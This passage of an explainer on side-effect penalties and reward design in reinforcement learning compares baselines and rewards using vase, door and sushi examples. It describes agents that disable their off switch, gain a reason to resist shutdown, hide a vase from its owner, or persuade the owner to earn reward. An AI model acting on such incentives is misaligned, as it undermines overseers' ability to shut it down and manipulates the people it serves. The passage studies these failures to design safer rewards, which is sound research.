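| Put back and broken, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left safe for three moves, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left safe for three moves, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Episode ends just after the rescue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-time reward is the same in every row, so it gives the agent no reason to keep the vase safe. Plain differences penalize the agent for putting the vase back on the belt, but at γ = 0.9 the later penalty is discounted, so the agent still gains 0.1. If the episode ends just after the rescue, all three rewards agree, so a designer who tested only such episodes would not discover the fault.

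The choice of reward also changes how the agent responds to a penalty. Suppose the rescue is worth 50, γ = 1, and keeping the vase would incur a penalty of c on each of 16 steps. With the one-time payment, the agent rescues the vase and puts it back for any positive c. With plain differences, rescuing the vase and putting it back earns nothing and may incur a penalty, so it is never better than doing nothing. The agent keeps the vase safe if c is below about 3.1 and otherwise never touches it. The vase still breaks if the penalty is too large, but the designer sees a task reward of 0, whereas the one-time payment would give 50 despite the broken vase.

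The potential could instead be 1 for any unbroken vase, including one on the belt. The rescue would then earn nothing, and the agent would lose 1 when the vase broke. Without discounting, a safe vase would still be worth 1 more than a broken one. But if the agent put the vase back on the belt and the episode ended before it broke, the agent would lose nothing.

### When undoing an effect is right

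Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that an agent sometimes should undo what it has done. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so the designer wants the agent to undo its own action by closing the door.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. To catch delayed effects, a stepwise penalty normally includes a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing more. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world in which the agent never opened the door, so the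 agent has a reason to close it.

Vika Krakovna's 2020 blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* adds the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. If the agent does nothing after accelerating, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and braking does not cancel that penalty. Braking would probably bring a further penalty, because it also changes what would happen by default.

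The stepwise penalty is thus one-sided, like the bicycle's bonus, but with the signs reversed. Rewarding the agent for improving the predicted outcome would give it a reason to close the door or brake. But it would also reward the agent for preserving options that other people were about to use up. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing the vase with a dish of sushi, which a hungry person eats at the end of the belt. Relative reachability and attainable utility with a starting-state baseline led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, although it earned no task reward for this.

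Refunds would also reward an agent for avoiding shutdown, since an agent that stays on has more options. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses for this reason. In their tests, the agent penalized only for losses disabled its off switch.

### Should the reward or the penalty protect the rescue?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, while an intact vase is the purpose of the rescue. The designer has to specify the task anyway, but can't be expected to list everything the agent should not do. They therefore suggest using the inaction baseline, which allows the agent to undo things, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that should last. For the belt, the task reward could be 1 in every state where the vase is intact, or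 where it is off the belt, and 0 otherwise. They do not report an experiment testing this proposal.

Taking the vase off the belt is a rescue, while taking the sushi off in the other version is interference. According to Krakovna's account for the Future of Life Institute, the agent earns a reward for removing the vase and none for removing the sushi. The agent makes much the same change to the world in both cases, so a penalty that ignores the task has little basis for treating them differently.

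Unlike a plain difference reward or an end-state reward, the proposed reward arrives at every step, which helps offset the inaction penalty that also applies at every step. If the reward is 1 per step and the penalty is below 1, keeping the vase is worthwhile however long the episode lasts. A difference reward gives only 1 in total, which has to cover the penalty for all the remaining steps. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, that single reward is equivalent to only 0.01 per step.

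Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding every state where the task is complete:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harmful side effects. This is a real difficulty, but a large one-time payment can have the same effect.
- Some tasks have no distinct finished state and earn rewards along the way. A potential could still cover such a task if the designer can score its progress.
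- The agent goes on earning after it finishes, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If it rescues the vase on move 2 of 20, it earns 19 by staying on and only 9 if someone switches it off after move 10.

Plain differences avoid the last problem because they give a reward of 1 for the rescue and nothing for staying on afterwards. The designer therefore has to choose between a reward that is more robust to a per-step penalty and one that gives the agent less reason to resist shutdown.

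Lindner and colleagues would rather improve the penalty. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to work out which states are consequences of completing the task. The baseline would discourage the agent from interfering with those consequences but allow it to undo anything else. This would protect the rescued vase and still let the agent close the door. The method needs a causal graph and a distinct goal state, and they leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

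Krakovna's post offers a simpler change for designers who can't rewrite the task reward. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. After the rescue, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. The post limits this method to tasks with infrequent rewards and no shaping terms. If the agent earned a shaping reward on every move, the baseline would restart on every move and become the stepwise baseline.

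In the replies to Victoria Krakovna (Vika), adamShimi asked whether the penalty should depend on whether the default outcome is good or bad. Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. Deciding what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which these penalties are designed to avoid. Stuart Armstrong argued that a penalty has to reflect more of what the states mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly away is fine. Krakovna replied that killing the pedestrian removes more options, so the existing measures already penalize it more. She later agreed that impact penalties are unlikely to work entirely without information about what the states mean.

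On AXRP in 2021, she said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. If so, the designer would still have to decide which effects matter, even with a better baseline. Writing the lasting effects into the task reward at least lets the designer inspect that decision.

### What the final state leaves out

An end-state reward for the vase takes no account of anything else in the room. An agent that breaks a second vase on its way to the belt earns the same 1 as one that walks around it. The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues show how readily agents accept such damage. Their agents earned 1 for each goal, such as a coin, with obstacles in the way that they could break or push into places from which they couldn't recover them. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, with interference counted separately for the sushi:

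| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to do future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, limited to tasks possible by default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents with only the task reward did all the damage the environment allowed. Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed when the task made returning impossible, because further damage then did not reduce the reward any further. The most successful extra reward was for keeping other tasks achievable, provided that they would have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. These results come from exact calculations on small grids. An agent using a neural-network approximation of the most successful method still caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and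 1.04 with three.

An end-state reward also doesn't penalize damage that the agent repairs before the end, just as Keramati and Gutkin's undiscounted case doesn't penalize temperature drift. That may be reasonable for a box that the agent moves aside and puts back, but not for a vase that somebody needed in the meantime. If the agent breaks a safe vase on move 3 and mends it on move 10, the total from a reward of 1 for every step with an intact vase would fall by 7. Plain differences would total 0 at γ = 1 and −0.81 + 0.39 = −0.42 at γ = 0.9.

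Rewards for the state of the vase can also put the agent in conflict with other people. Suppose that after the rescue, the owner decides to throw the vase away. Under an end-state reward or plain differences, this would lower the agent's total reward by 1, so the agent has a reason to hide the vase. An agent given a one-time reward for the rescue keeps it whatever happens to the vase, so it has no reason to interfere.

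Comparing the outcome with what would happen by default doesn't solve this, because by default the belt breaks the vase, and the task is to prevent that. The designer could instead count only the changes the agent causes, but then the differences would no longer cancel. Each time the owner put the vase back on the belt, the agent would lose nothing and could earn another 1 by taking it off again.

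A better potential would also be 1 when the owner has chosen to dispose of the vase. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the vase, but the designer would have to anticipate the owner's decision and record it in the state. The agent must also be unable to cause that record to be made, or it could earn the reward by persuading the owner to throw the vase away.
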